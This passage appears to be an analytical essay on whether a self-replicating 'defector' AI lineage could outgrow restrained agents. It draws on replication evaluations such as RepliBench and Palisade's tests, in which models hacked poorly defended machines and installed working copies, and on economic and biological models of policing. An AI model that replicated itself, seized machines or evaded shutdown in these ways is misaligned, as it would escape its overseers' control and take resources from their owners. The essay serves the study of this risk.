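In a hypothetical example, a copy earns $3,300 a month and pays $3,000 for its server and other running costs, leaving a surplus of $300. Starting another copy costs $1,500. With no shutdowns, the lineage grows at 300/1,500 = 0.2, or 20% a month, and doubles about every three and a half months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

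| Assumption | Monthly growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 3.5 months |
| Running costs rise by 5% | 10% | 6.9 months |
| Running costs rise by 10% | 0% | never |
| Starting a copy costs half as much | 40% | 1.7 months |
| 5% of copies shut down each month | 15% | 4.6 months |
| A new copy needs a month before it earns | 17% | 4.1 months |

Because the surplus is a small difference between two large sums, a modest change in price can halve growth or stop it. An agent with higher earnings could absorb a larger change. Shutdowns also make it possible again for a lineage to die out early by chance. With u/c = 0.2 and d = 0.05, the extinction formula gives a single founder's lineage a 25% chance of dying out.

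Copying time hardly matters here. If each new copy took an hour to start earning, the doubling time would still be three and a half months. If money and hardware were unlimited and every copy made another every 50 minutes, one copy would become more than 4,000 in ten hours. The lineage in the example has to pay for its growth, so it doubles about 3,000 times more slowly.

The surplus would not stay constant either. Bostrom expects that if uploads could copy themselves freely, their numbers would outrun economic growth and drive average income down until frequent copying became impossible. A welfare programme that guaranteed every upload an income would quickly go bankrupt. In the formula, u shrinks towards zero as the copies compete for work, so a lineage can slow down even if nobody tries to stop it.

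### What tests have measured

People worried about AI replication before they could measure it well. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had warned that the ability to spread independently could be a key sign of danger, according to *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći* (2026), an article on the Croatian news site tportal. The UK AI Security Institute then built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that test separate parts of replication, including obtaining weights, money and computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine. In one task, a model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

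The UK AI Security Institute tracked 11 of these evaluations over time, normally repeating each task ten times per model. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well on simplified tasks that involved obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep them running.

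A score of 60% on separate tasks doesn't mean a 60% chance of replicating. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time, although it could sometimes retry a failed stage. The institute also warns that its tasks are simpler than the real actions, and it judged the models of the time unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

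In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the RepliBench paper and a study by Pan and colleagues that reported successful replication. Three reviewers independently scored how well each study measured what it claimed to measure and how far its results applied outside the laboratory. They counted Pan and colleagues' work as weak evidence that AI systems could replicate autonomously, and the RepliBench paper as weak evidence that they couldn't. Neither study showed sustained replication past realistic obstacles such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection. Uuk and colleagues therefore rated the evidence "speculative", by which they meant that it conflicted, not that replication was improbable. Their review appeared in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

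Palisade's experiments, published in May 2026, tested the whole sequence. The researchers told models to break into another computer on a controlled network and set up a working copy there. The machines had deliberate security flaws, which the models had to find themselves. Palisade ran more than a thousand experiments with different instructions, goals and types of flaw.

In one series of 124 runs, Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77. In the other 47, it gained full control of the target about 30 times, located the model files about 12 times, and produced a working copy 9 times, or 19%. Most of the failures came after the break-in, which fits the institute's finding that installing a copy is harder than the earlier steps. With only 47 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be between 10% and 33%. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded 33% of the time, but this is therefore not clear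 evidence that it was better at the task.

A defector could be an exact copy of a restrained agent. Agents with the same weights refused in some runs and complied in others, so a copy may not always show restraint, particularly if someone gives it different instructions.

Closed models achieved the highest success rates. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) lists several generations of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude among those tested. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81%, but because its weights aren't public, the researchers had it install a Qwen model instead of copying itself. The new copy would have attacked the next machine with Qwen's abilities and Qwen's much lower success rate. The growth of a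 lineage therefore depends on the rates at which the Qwen models copied themselves.

Palisade also let the copies copy themselves. Starting in the United States, Qwen3.6-27B spread to machines in Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per successful step. The chain took two hours and 41 minutes, tportal reports, and the researchers ended it after three steps while the last copy was still active. The test shows that a copy can make further copies, as the definition of a replicator requires, but it doesn't demonstrate exponential growth because no copy made more than one successor.

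Experts disagree about how much the experiments show about real networks. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* (2026) quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought that even medium-level monitoring would make the results look far less frightening, partly because moving about 100 gigabytes to every new machine is easy to notice. The experiments support only the narrower claim that some openly available models can complete the sequence when a person tells them to and the target is poorly defended.

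Anthropic reported similar results in October 2026, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). In simplified tests that left out some security steps, Anthropic found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. Reuters adds that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (individual weights) could also replicate but struggled to complete the whole process. Qwen3.6-27B is in that size range and completed Palisade's version about a third of the time, so success evidently depends a good deal on the test.

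### Copying without paying

These results are much better evidence of whether a model can start a copy than of whether the copy can support itself. Palisade's copies ran on machines that the researchers had prepared, and they never had to find a customer or pay a bill. The UK AI Security Institute did test simplified ways of obtaining money, but passing such a test once does not show that a copy could earn more than its rent every month. The experiments therefore give some information about the technical part of c in the growth formula and almost none about u.

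A defector that takes over other people's computers avoids the rent. Its growth depends on how many suitable machines it can break into and how long it keeps each one, and could be much faster than in the example above. Most computers can't run a model that needs two H100s, but more could run a smaller one. Reuters reports that Anthropic said its experiments suggested small models may be only months away from replicating on internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. But a model small enough to run on a smart oven would probably be worse at earning money and at breaking into other devices.

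## What the defector can grow on

The growth rates in the last section depended on a surplus of a few hundred dollars per copy, which lasts only while new copies can still find servers and customers. Those resources may be idle and available to anyone who pays the going price. They may all have owners already, protected by courts and police. Or they may be unclaimed, like almost everything in space. Which of these is true determines how far the defector can grow and whether the others face dilution, in which they keep what they have but their share shrinks, or dispossession.

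### Idle servers

The ecologist David Tilman worked out a rule for competition over a single scarce resource. Each type of organism has a resource level, called R* ("R star"), above which its numbers rise and below which they fall. Suppose one alga needs 10 units of phosphate per litre of water to maintain its numbers, and another needs 8. Living alone, the first multiplies until it has reduced the phosphate to 10 units. The second can still grow at that level, so it spreads until only 8 units are left, and the first dies out. The type with the lowest R* displaces the others, even if they multiply much faster when the resource is plentiful.

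In a market for rented servers, scarcity raises the price, so the counterpart of a low R* is the ability to pay a high rent. The copies in the earlier example each earned $3,300 a month and cost $1,500 to start. If 5% of them shut down every month, the lineage has to spend $75 a month per copy on replacements, so it can maintain its numbers until running costs per copy rise from $3,000 to $3,225. If agents of this kind expanded freely, they would bid up rents until costs reached that level, and a less productive agent could not get started. An agent that earned only $3,200 per copy, for instance, can't maintain its numbers once costs pass $3,125.

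Self-limiting agents never push rents that high. They stop growing at their cap while running costs are still $3,000, which leaves even the less productive agent with $200 a month from each copy. After replacing its losses, it grows by about 8% a month. A restrained majority therefore lacks the protection that an ordinary resident population has under Tilman's rule, and a defector can invade even if it is less productive than the majority.

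The invasion stops when the idle servers run out. If there are 150,000 servers and the majority's 99,900 copies occupy one each, the defector can fill the remaining 50,100, a third of the total. With a million servers, it would end up with 90%. As long as the supply is fixed and the defector can afford the rent, its final share of the servers is the share the others leave idle, so the majority risks less the closer to capacity it stops growing. Higher rents, however, encourage manufacturers to build more servers. If only the defector rents the new ones, its share keeps rising as they are built.

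So far the majority has only been diluted, but rising rents can also dispossess it. If its owners take $100 a month from each copy's earnings for themselves, they can replace lost copies only while running costs are at or below $3,125. A defector that is equally productive but reinvests everything can push costs to $3,225 without anyone stealing or breaking a contract, and the owners must then give up their income or let their fleets shrink. The less productive defector would stop growing at $3,125, where the owners could keep their income and still barely replace lost copies.

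Tilman's rule applies when a single resource limits everyone. When two resources are scarce, two types can coexist if each runs short of a different one. An agent with loyal customers but expensive servers might survive alongside one with cheap servers and few customers.

### When everything has an owner

Filling idle servers doesn't make the defector rich. Once rents have risen to the most it can afford, it spends everything it earns on running and replacing copies, and the gains go to the servers' owners. The defector can therefore outnumber the other agents and still have less wealth than they do.

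The gap between a lineage's numbers and its wealth is widest when every resource has an owner and nobody can take it without paying. Suppose a lineage begins as one agent with a millionth of the world's wealth and grows to a million copies. If the copies earn no more than they cost, the lineage may outnumber everybody else, but it still owns only a millionth of the wealth, or a trillionth per copy.

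A forum post called *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists ways humanity might avoid a future where the average person lives near subsistence. One is defensive technology so strong that a nation, or even a family, could limit its own numbers and keep out invaders and immigrants. A commenter replied that this might protect incomes inside such communities but would not keep the world's median income high. Both claims can be true, because the median reflects the incomes of the most numerous group. But median income doesn't show who decides how resources are used. A later comment imagines one individual with half the world's income while everyone else lives at subsistence, and points out that this individual could still preserve much of nature.

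Bostrom makes a similar concession in a footnote. He writes that strict enforcement of property rights might confine the damage to resources the eudaemonic agents didn't own. He also allows that their rivals, such as property-owning robots without feelings, might add enough to total wealth to benefit them on balance. The eudaemonic agents could then have a smaller share of the total but more wealth than before.

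Ownership gives less protection where a society hands out votes or welfare payments per head. If every copy gets a vote, a lineage with a million copies can vote itself part of everyone else's wealth. Hanson thought that rules such as "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification for this reason. Bostrom counts legislation that unfairly favours the maximizers as a subtle form of robbery. A restrained majority would therefore have to decide who gets a vote or a welfare payment, as well as guard against theft.

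### Saving more than the others

A lineage can still gain share lawfully by saving more of its income than the others do. The economists Blume and Easley proved a result of this kind in 1992, as they explain in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). In their model, each trader saves part of its wealth each period and divides the savings among claims that each pay out only if a particular event happens. A trader that saves at the highest rate and divides its savings according to the true probabilities eventually owns all the wealth, provided no other trader does equally well.

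The mechanism resembles a betting pool. Everyone who backed the event that happens shares the payout in proportion to the money they put on it. In each period, the ratio of trader A's wealth to trader B's therefore changes by the factor

(σ_A/σ_B) × (α_A/α_B),

where σ is the fraction of wealth each one saves and α is the fraction of those savings each one put on what happened.

Suppose the event is the toss of a fair coin. A defector saves 99% of its wealth and puts 60% of its savings on heads and 40% on tails, while a restrained agent saves 98% and splits its savings evenly. The ratio of the defector's wealth to the restrained agent's rises by 21% when heads comes up and falls by 19% when tails does. After one heads and one tails, it is down by 2%. At that pace the ratio halves about every 70 tosses, so the defector falls behind in the long run even though it saves more.

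The result depends on complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim on every possible event. Blume and Easley found that without complete markets, traders with less accurate beliefs can drive out those with better ones. Overoptimistic traders may push asset prices so high that well-informed traders choose to spend more now and save less, until they have nothing left. Nobody can insure against everything that might happen to an AI business, so an overconfident agent that keeps expanding might sometimes beat a majority that judges the risks better.

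A lineage that saves more than the others catches up slowly if the difference in growth is small. According to the share equation, a lineage that starts with a millionth of the total and grows one percentage point a year faster, for example at 5% against 4%, takes about 1,380 years to reach parity. A higher return, or more spending by the others, shortens this time. The table shows how long the same lineage takes if everyone earns the same return, the lineage reinvests all of its return, and the others spend either a fifth or all of theirs.

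| Annual return | Others spend a fifth | Others spend everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1,380 years | about 276 years |
| 20% | about 345 years | about 69 years |
| 100% | about 69 years | about 14 years |

At today's rates of return, a majority can spend a good part of its income for a thousand years before a tiny rival catches up just by saving more. If the economy grows as fast as some people expect after AI automates most work, a majority with the same spending habits could lose its lead within a lifetime.

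In this model, traders accumulate wealth but do not reproduce. Blume and Easley (2008) warn in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* against reading their work as biology, since it contains no clear counterpart to genes or inheritance. A single agent that never copied itself could end up with all the wealth, so a limit on copies is not necessarily a limit on wealth. A self-limiting agent that stops at a hundred copies can put its surplus into power stations, or lend it to the defector and collect interest. It falls behind only if more copies of itself would have earned a better return than any other investment. An agent that limits its total use of resources, and so has no reason to accumulate them, is in a much weaker position.

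Copying has one financial advantage, which is that it spreads risk. If a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise, an agent that stakes all its money ten times in a row has a 0.6% chance of having any left. If a thousand copies each stake their own money on separate bets, about 600 double it and 400 go broke, so the lineage gains about 20%. Hanson expected selection to favour uploads willing to make a copy that will probably run out of money and face eviction from its hardware, because the occasional success pays for the failures. The advantage disappears if one event can ruin all the copies. An investor can also get much of the same benefit by buying small stakes in many businesses.

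### Agents that live on wages

Courts protect people's houses, but they don't protect their salaries from competition. Hanson argues that a few minds willing to copy themselves could drive down wages and ruin those who live by selling their work, without taking any of their property.

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She agrees to be copied if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. She needs no savings, because a lender can pay for the copy's hardware and take repayment from its wages. She keeps making copies until lawyers' wages fall to the minimum she would accept for a copy. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though more lawyers are working than before, and a large fraction of the new ones are copies of her. Other professions are safe only for a while, because lenders could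 also finance copies that train for a new trade.

Hanson thought that employers would take time to absorb so many workers, and that a large group of identical copies might do poorly in work that rewards varied ideas. But the copies could benefit from being identical where customers value a standard service from a supplier they already trust.

Hanson says that "even a few such uploads" would be enough, and explains in a footnote that he means too many to conspire to keep wages high. That condition matters for a lone defector, because its lineage lowers its own income when it floods the market. Hanson expects some families of copies to decide centrally how many to make so that they can control prices. If the wage falls by the same amount with every added copy, such a family earns the most by making half as many copies as open competition would produce. A defector that wants income therefore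 has a reason to stop early, at least until a second defector appears. One that only wants as many copies as possible has no such reason, but it will have less money to invest.

Owners of capital may gain from the same fall in wages, because cheap labour makes factories, land and computers more valuable. Hanson argued that if ordinary people held a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, the loan repayments could more than make up for their lost wages. They could stop working and still get richer. For this to happen, lenders would have to be free to collect, for example by refusing credit to any copy whose family had deliberately defaulted. People would also have to diversify beforehand, perhaps by selling a fraction of their future wages for shares in a fund. Hanson admitted that many might not do so and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

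The thousand agents in the opening example are wage earners in this sense. They rent their servers and don't own their customers. If a defector can do the same work for $2,900 a month per copy while each of them costs $3,000 to run, they have to shut down, however well the law protects property. This is close to dispossession, although nobody has taken anything they owned. Agents that had bought their servers would also lose customers, but they could rent the machines to the defector.

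### Unclaimed resources

Ownership can't protect a majority's share of things that nobody owns yet. In his article for Forethought, Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. An agent that captured two billionths would have more energy than all the sunlight reaching the planet. Everyone else could keep everything they have on Earth and still end up with a trivial share.

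Davidson leaves open whether a country could seize more than 99% of the solar system's energy without already producing more than 99% of the world's output. One might expect a country with 60% of output to get about 60% of the new resources, particularly if other countries see what is at stake and send their own expeditions. But the leader might persuade them to stand aside by credibly promising not to infringe their sovereignty, or the first country to arrive might gain such an advantage that it takes nearly everything.

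Even dividing resources in proportion to output could matter, because it can make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives one country 90% of world output, and it claims 90% of the solar system. Other countries eventually catch up in technology once the leader reaches the limits of what technology can do, but the leader still holds 90% of the solar system. A defector could lock in a brief advantage in the same way.

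If claims follow economic size, a defector with a thousandth of the economy gets a thousandth of the solar system. It can get much more only if the others claim less than their share. Self-limiting agents might do that, but they don't have to, because they can claim resources without using them. If everyone respects claims, they can claim their part of the Sun's output and leave it untouched for a million years. This would turn the race for unclaimed resources into the case where everything has an owner. But somebody would have to enforce claims to unused resources, which has often been difficult on Earth.

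Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considered what happens when nobody can enforce such claims. He imagined colonists who spread between "oases" such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and builds a colony, which launches more seeds. Whoever lands first gets the oasis, because a claim seems hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The colonists' values differ or can change, and each colony decides for itself.

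The number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next oases is

G = R/(C × A),

where R is the resources it has built up by the launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Waiting longer raises R, while faster or tougher seeds cost more. Now suppose that colonies at the frontier deliver two surviving seeds each. Some of their descendants could launch a little earlier, or send their seeds a little farther, and accept fewer survivors in return. They would pull ahead, and because they still more than replace themselves, they would become the new frontier. The process stops only when G has fallen to 1. At the frontier, then, just one seed per colony survives on average, and the colonists have turned all their capacity for growth into speed.

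Colonists who fall behind do little better if they keep the values that selection favoured at the front, because they launch again as soon as they can to catch up instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The fastest colonists skip whatever can't support rapid growth, which Hanson thought might include most starlight and the bulk of most stars. A slower wave could come through later and use it. He considers his neglect of such later waves perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. So even without property rights, a restrained majority might lose the richest sites and still have a great deal to live on.

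Hanson derived the model from assumptions, and observation has done little to test it. He proposed it partly to explain why the stars around us look unused even if colonists once passed through, but he concedes that nothing in astronomy is puzzling if civilizations that colonize space are very rare. The argument also needs many generations for selection to act on differences. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts Hanson's short hops with colonization over very long distances, which takes few generations. It suggests that competition among the colonists might then lead to different strategies.

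Geometry limits how fast any colonizer can gain resources. Bostrom notes that even if a civilization expanded in all directions at the speed of light, it would add resources only in proportion to the square of the elapsed time, while an unrestrained population can grow exponentially. If resources are spread evenly, the total grows as the cube of time, so its growth rate is 3/t, or 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. A lineage that doubled its copies every year would soon have almost nothing for each of them. Its growth rate can't stay above that of its territory, so the share equation, which assumes a constant advantage, stops applying.

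Under these conditions, speed and an early start matter more than skill at copying. If two civilizations expand into separate regions and one travels at 79% of the other's speed, it still ends up with about half as much volume. If they expand through the same region under Hanson's first-come rule, the faster one takes the best oases first. The slower one may keep all its home territory if it can defend it, but it gets almost none of the new territory.

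In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later version of the argument, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Some might want to strip their surroundings as fast as possible, and others to disturb them as little as possible. Without coordination, competition would select among these attitudes, whether or not anyone liked the result. Hanson observes that living things coordinate only locally. Genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete for scarce resources.

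## Self-restraint and policing in living populations

In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals restrain their reproduction, much as the self-limiting agents do, and breed less than their food supply would allow. He suggested that mass gatherings, such as flocks of starlings at dusk, help them judge how crowded they are. On his account, groups without this restraint would exhaust their food and die out, and restrained groups would replace them.

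The ornithologist David Lack and the evolutionary biologists George Williams and John Maynard Smith objected that a mutant within the group could ruin this arrangement by breeding freely. As in Hardin's argument about human families, free breeders would replace restrained ones, usually long before the group itself died out. Most biologists agreed with the critics.

Lack also doubted that there was much restraint to explain. Suppose a pair of birds raises the most chicks by laying eight eggs. It raises five, while a pair that lays twelve can't feed them all and raises only three. The pair that lays eight isn't sacrificing any offspring. Likewise, an AI agent that stops at a hundred copies because the next one would lose money isn't giving anything up. A defector can outgrow self-limiting agents only if their restraint sacrifices growth.

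### Restraint without police

The mutant's advantage is certain only within a single group. Suppose two ponds hold 100 animals each. In the first, 90 are restrained and 10 are not, and in the second the numbers are reversed. Food stays plentiful in the first pond, so over a season its restrained animals multiply fivefold and its unrestrained ones sixfold. The second pond is overgrazed, so its restrained animals only replace themselves, while its unrestrained ones double. The restrained share falls in both ponds, from 90% to 88% in the first and from 10% to 5% in the second. But across both ponds combined it rises from 50% to 66%, because the first pond produces so many more animals.

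That gain doesn't last by itself, because the unrestrained animals keep increasing their share of each pond's population. For restraint to persist, overgrazed ponds have to empty, and restrained animals have to recolonize them before unrestrained ones arrive. This can work if animals rarely travel far, so that most live among their own kind and suffer the effects of its behaviour.

Theorists have applied this reasoning to diseases. According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, most models predict milder parasites where movement is restricted. A parasite that spreads aggressively soon runs out of healthy hosts nearby, an effect known as self-shading, while milder parasites still have some left to infect.

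In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested the idea with T4, a virus that kills the bacterium *E. coli*. They grew both in plastic plates with 96 small wells, each holding a separate population. In one treatment a robot moved liquid only between nearby wells, and in the other it could move liquid between any two. A virus that wiped out the bacteria in its well had to reach another well to survive.

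Restricted migration favoured "prudent" viruses, which were less infectious and less harmful to their hosts, while unrestricted migration favoured "rapacious" ones, which entered and left their hosts quickly. The rapacious viruses displaced the prudent ones when both competed for the same bacteria, but the prudent ones produced more virus when they had the bacteria to themselves. Restricted migration preserved restraint even though, as later work showed, mutations in a single gene were enough to make a virus rapacious.

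Bacteria can evolve restraint too. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr combined three strains of *E. coli*: one that produced toxins, one that the toxins killed, and one that was resistant. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the toxin producer. A resistant strain that grows too fast can therefore harm itself, because it displaces the producers that were killing the sensitive bacteria, and the sensitive bacteria then displace it.

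Every 12 hours, the researchers diluted each well into fresh medium and moved some bacteria between wells. After the last transfer, they took eight samples of the resistant strain from each of five repetitions per treatment and measured how well they competed with their common ancestor. The resistant strain evolved to be least competitive when all three strains were present and migration was limited to neighbouring wells. It became more competitive when migration was unrestricted or when it grew alone. In computer simulations, shuffling the wells that held only resistant bacteria also produced faster growers. Restraint therefore depended on fast growth having harmful consequences that fell mainly on the fast growers' own patch.

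Patches don't always favour restraint, though. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues used viruses that killed their hosts faster when several infected the same cell, but spread less well to new hosts. They let a mixture of fast and slow killers compete in 24 sets of 12 patches for about 20 virus generations. Low transmission can protect the local supply of hosts, so a type may spare its surroundings simply because it is bad at spreading. A patchy population can therefore favour a virus that spreads poorly, even if it is wasteful and kills quickly.

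Experiments with RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, show that the outcome depends heavily on the conditions. Researchers at the University of Tokyo used "host" RNAs, which encode a protein that copies RNA, and "parasite" RNAs, which use this protein but don't encode it. Tiny droplets of water in oil kept the parasites from reaching every host at once. In one experiment, the researchers transferred 20% of the mixture to fresh ingredients every five hours. The RNAs diversified into five lineages and kept replicating for more than 240 generations.

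*Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system* (Yukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, which ran for 5,000 hours, or about 1,600 generations, in an automated reactor. This time diversity fell and the RNAs frequently went extinct. The abstract attributes the loss of diversity mainly to frequent dilution, which left less time for copying. It links the extinctions to highly competitive parasites and to hosts that had become worse at replicating. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) instead explains the result by the droplets mixing too often. Because mixing may not be the main cause, the experiment is weaker evidence for the protective effect of patches than Kerr's, which deliberately varied the migration pattern.

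### Policing in insect colonies

Many worker bees and wasps have functioning ovaries but don't lay eggs. They might hold back to help close relatives, or because other members of the colony would destroy their eggs (policing). Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared these explanations across nine wasp species and the honeybee. They defined the effectiveness of policing as 1 minus the survival of workers' eggs relative to the queen's. At 98% effectiveness, a worker's egg is one-fiftieth as likely to survive as a queen's.

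| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen | Relatedness among workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 0.75 |
| Red wasp | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% | 0.58 |
| Norwegian wasp | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% | 0.71 |
| European hornet | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% | 0.68 |
| Honeybee | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% | 0.30 |
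| Common wasp | 100.0% | 1.0% | 29.7% | 0.51 |

Across all ten species, fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective, with a correlation of −0.94 when policing was measured on a logarithmic scale. Closely related species aren't independent evidence, but the relationship also held when the researchers corrected for shared ancestry. Policing apparently has to be very thorough to work well, since 94% effectiveness in the Norwegian wasp still left 8% of workers with active ovaries.

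In colonies with a queen, workers showed less restraint in laying eggs where they were more closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if kinship were the main reason for restraint. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, closer relatives did show more restraint, so kinship matters when there is no policing. The share of honeybee workers with active ovaries rose about 500-fold when the queen was absent. This increase doesn't measure the effect of policing alone, because a colony without a queen has also lost its main source of eggs, which gives workers more reason to lay their own.

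Low relatedness can itself explain why insects police one another. Biologists measure relatedness by how likely two animals are to share genes through recent common descent. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. If the queen has mated equally with n males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

1/8 + 1/(4n).

A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/8 if the queen mated with one male, but it falls below 1/4 if the queen mated with more than two, and is only 0.15 with ten. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so a worker that destroys another worker's egg makes room for a son of the queen, who is a closer relative. Restraint in the hive therefore persists partly because each worker gains by stopping the others from reproducing.

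Policing can also deter workers from trying to reproduce. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) argue that this explains why so few workers in many species try. If other insects destroy nearly all of a worker's eggs, she passes on more of her genes by raising the queen's offspring. She doesn't have to understand this, because natural selection favours workers that don't waste effort on eggs. Policing is rarely needed in such a colony, so it looks less important than it is.

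### Enforcement from genes to societies

Insects are only one of many cases that Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) review in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*. They define enforcement as an action that evolves at least partly because it reduces selfish behaviour within a cooperative group. To describe very different cases in the same way, they write the selfishness that one individual experiences as

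y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ,

where z is how selfish each partner is and β is how strongly that partner affects the individual. Suppose an agent trades equally with ten partners, and only one of them cheats, with z = 1. Then y = 0.1. The agent can reduce this to 0.01 by cutting its dealings with the cheat by nine tenths, which lowers β, or by forcing the cheat to behave nine tenths better, which lowers z. A cloud provider that refuses to host a defector would be using the first method. A regulator that makes the defector obey a cap would be using the second.

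Ågren and colleagues built mathematical models of systems ranging from early replicating molecules to partnerships between species. In every model, selfish types undermined cooperation when there was no enforcement, and enforcement evolved under some conditions. It could fail to evolve, or be less effective, when it greatly reduced the enforcers' fitness. One of their examples from nature is the P element, a piece of DNA that copies itself within the genome of a fruit fly and can make the fly's offspring sterile. American fruit fly populations evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years.

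A silenced copy can stay in the genome. Transposons, the family of self-copying DNA that includes the P element, make up about half of the human genome, yet they mostly don't stop the body from working. Enforcement can therefore limit the damage from a replicator without keeping its share small. That would be acceptable to someone who cared only about what the defector did with its servers, but not to someone who objected to how large a share it had.

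Engelhardt and Taborsky accepted the review's central claim but criticized its broad definition of enforcement. They thought the word was misleading and wanted to separate controlling others by helping them from controlling them by harming them. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) rejected both points in a published reply. The distinction does matter for AI, because rewarding an agent for staying small and shutting it down require different powers. The review's sample is also skewed. Groups that never found a way to control defectors may have collapsed before biologists could study them, so the presence of enforcement in surviving groups doesn't show how often new groups develop it.

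Policing can fail even in honeybees. Ågren and colleagues point to lineages of workers that lay eggs, escape policing and can destroy whole colonies. The best-known example is a lineage of Cape honeybees in South Africa, whose workers can produce near-copies of themselves without mating. They enter colonies of another subspecies and reproduce there. This case is close to that of a lone defector, because a single lineage of near-identical bees can spread through societies that control almost all their own members.

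### Cancer as a defector

A cancer is a lineage of cells that keeps dividing when normal cells would stop. The cells around it all descend from one fertilized egg, so they are almost identical, as copies of an AI are. The body's defences have to deal with rare copying errors that remove the limits on division.

Signs of trouble in an animal cell, such as damaged DNA or too much division, often trigger a built-in process that kills the cell. Natural selection can favour this process, even though the dead cell leaves no descendants, because its genetically identical relatives survive and pass on the same genes. Elephants have several copies of TP53, a gene involved in this response, while humans have only one, and elephant cells kill themselves much more readily when their DNA is damaged. Ågren and colleagues suggest that this may explain why elephants die of cancer less often than humans despite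 their size.

Other defences act if a cell doesn't die. Many tumour-promoting mutations in blood stem cells also make the cells more likely to mature into a type that no longer divides. Healthy tissue can push out clumps of cancerous cells, and the immune system can destroy those that remain. A defector has to get past all of these defences, which is much harder than getting past one.

Even so, about one person in five develops cancer at some point in life. The defences very rarely fail in any given cell, but a human body contains roughly 30 trillion cells at any one time, and a single surviving lineage can cause cancer.

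A tumour that kills its host normally dies too. Its cells can't live without the body's blood supply, and they have no ordinary route into another body. Even if they reached one, the new host's immune system would usually recognize them as foreign. Each new cancer therefore has to start from healthy cells, and can't inherit the traits that helped an earlier tumour evade the immune system.

Tasmanian devils get a facial cancer that spreads from one animal to another when they bite each other's faces and living tumour cells pass into the wound. The devils have little variety in the genes that help the immune system recognize foreign tissue, so their bodies don't reliably reject the cells. The cancer has threatened the whole species, although the devils seem to be evolving resistance. An AI defector that can move between companies' networks is more like this tumour than an ordinary one, because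 the collapse of its first host would not stop it.

### Recognizing a parasite

Defences against replicators can also evolve in software. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, simulated short computer programs on a grid. A program could attach to a neighbour and copy it one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. Some errors produced parasites, programs that others could copy but that could not copy others. Parasites had an advantage because they needed no copying instructions, so they could be shorter and take less time to copy.

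Earlier versions of the simulation, where any program could meet any other, quickly ended in extinction. On the grid, replicators could spread into empty spaces ahead of the parasites, but 12 of the 20 runs still ended in extinction. The other eight lasted the full two million time steps, and the replicators in them developed several defences.

One defence was to copy more slowly. Before reproducing, a replicator copied its own instructions over themselves, which changed nothing but took time. Suppose copying a replicator takes 60 steps and copying a parasite takes 20, so the parasite is three times as fast. If both first have to wait 60 steps, the times become 120 and 80, and the parasite is only one and a half times as fast. Requiring a fixed amount of extra time or compute for every AI copy would likewise reduce the advantage of agents that need less to copy themselves, if a defector couldn't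 avoid the requirement.

The replicators also evolved a test. During copying, control passed to the program about to be copied, which had to contain the right instruction to return control. Parasites without that instruction wasted time and weren't copied. New parasites that could pass the test soon appeared, and the replicators evolved more checks. At one point in a run that the researchers examined closely, only 323 of 5,671 interactions involved parasites, less than 6%.

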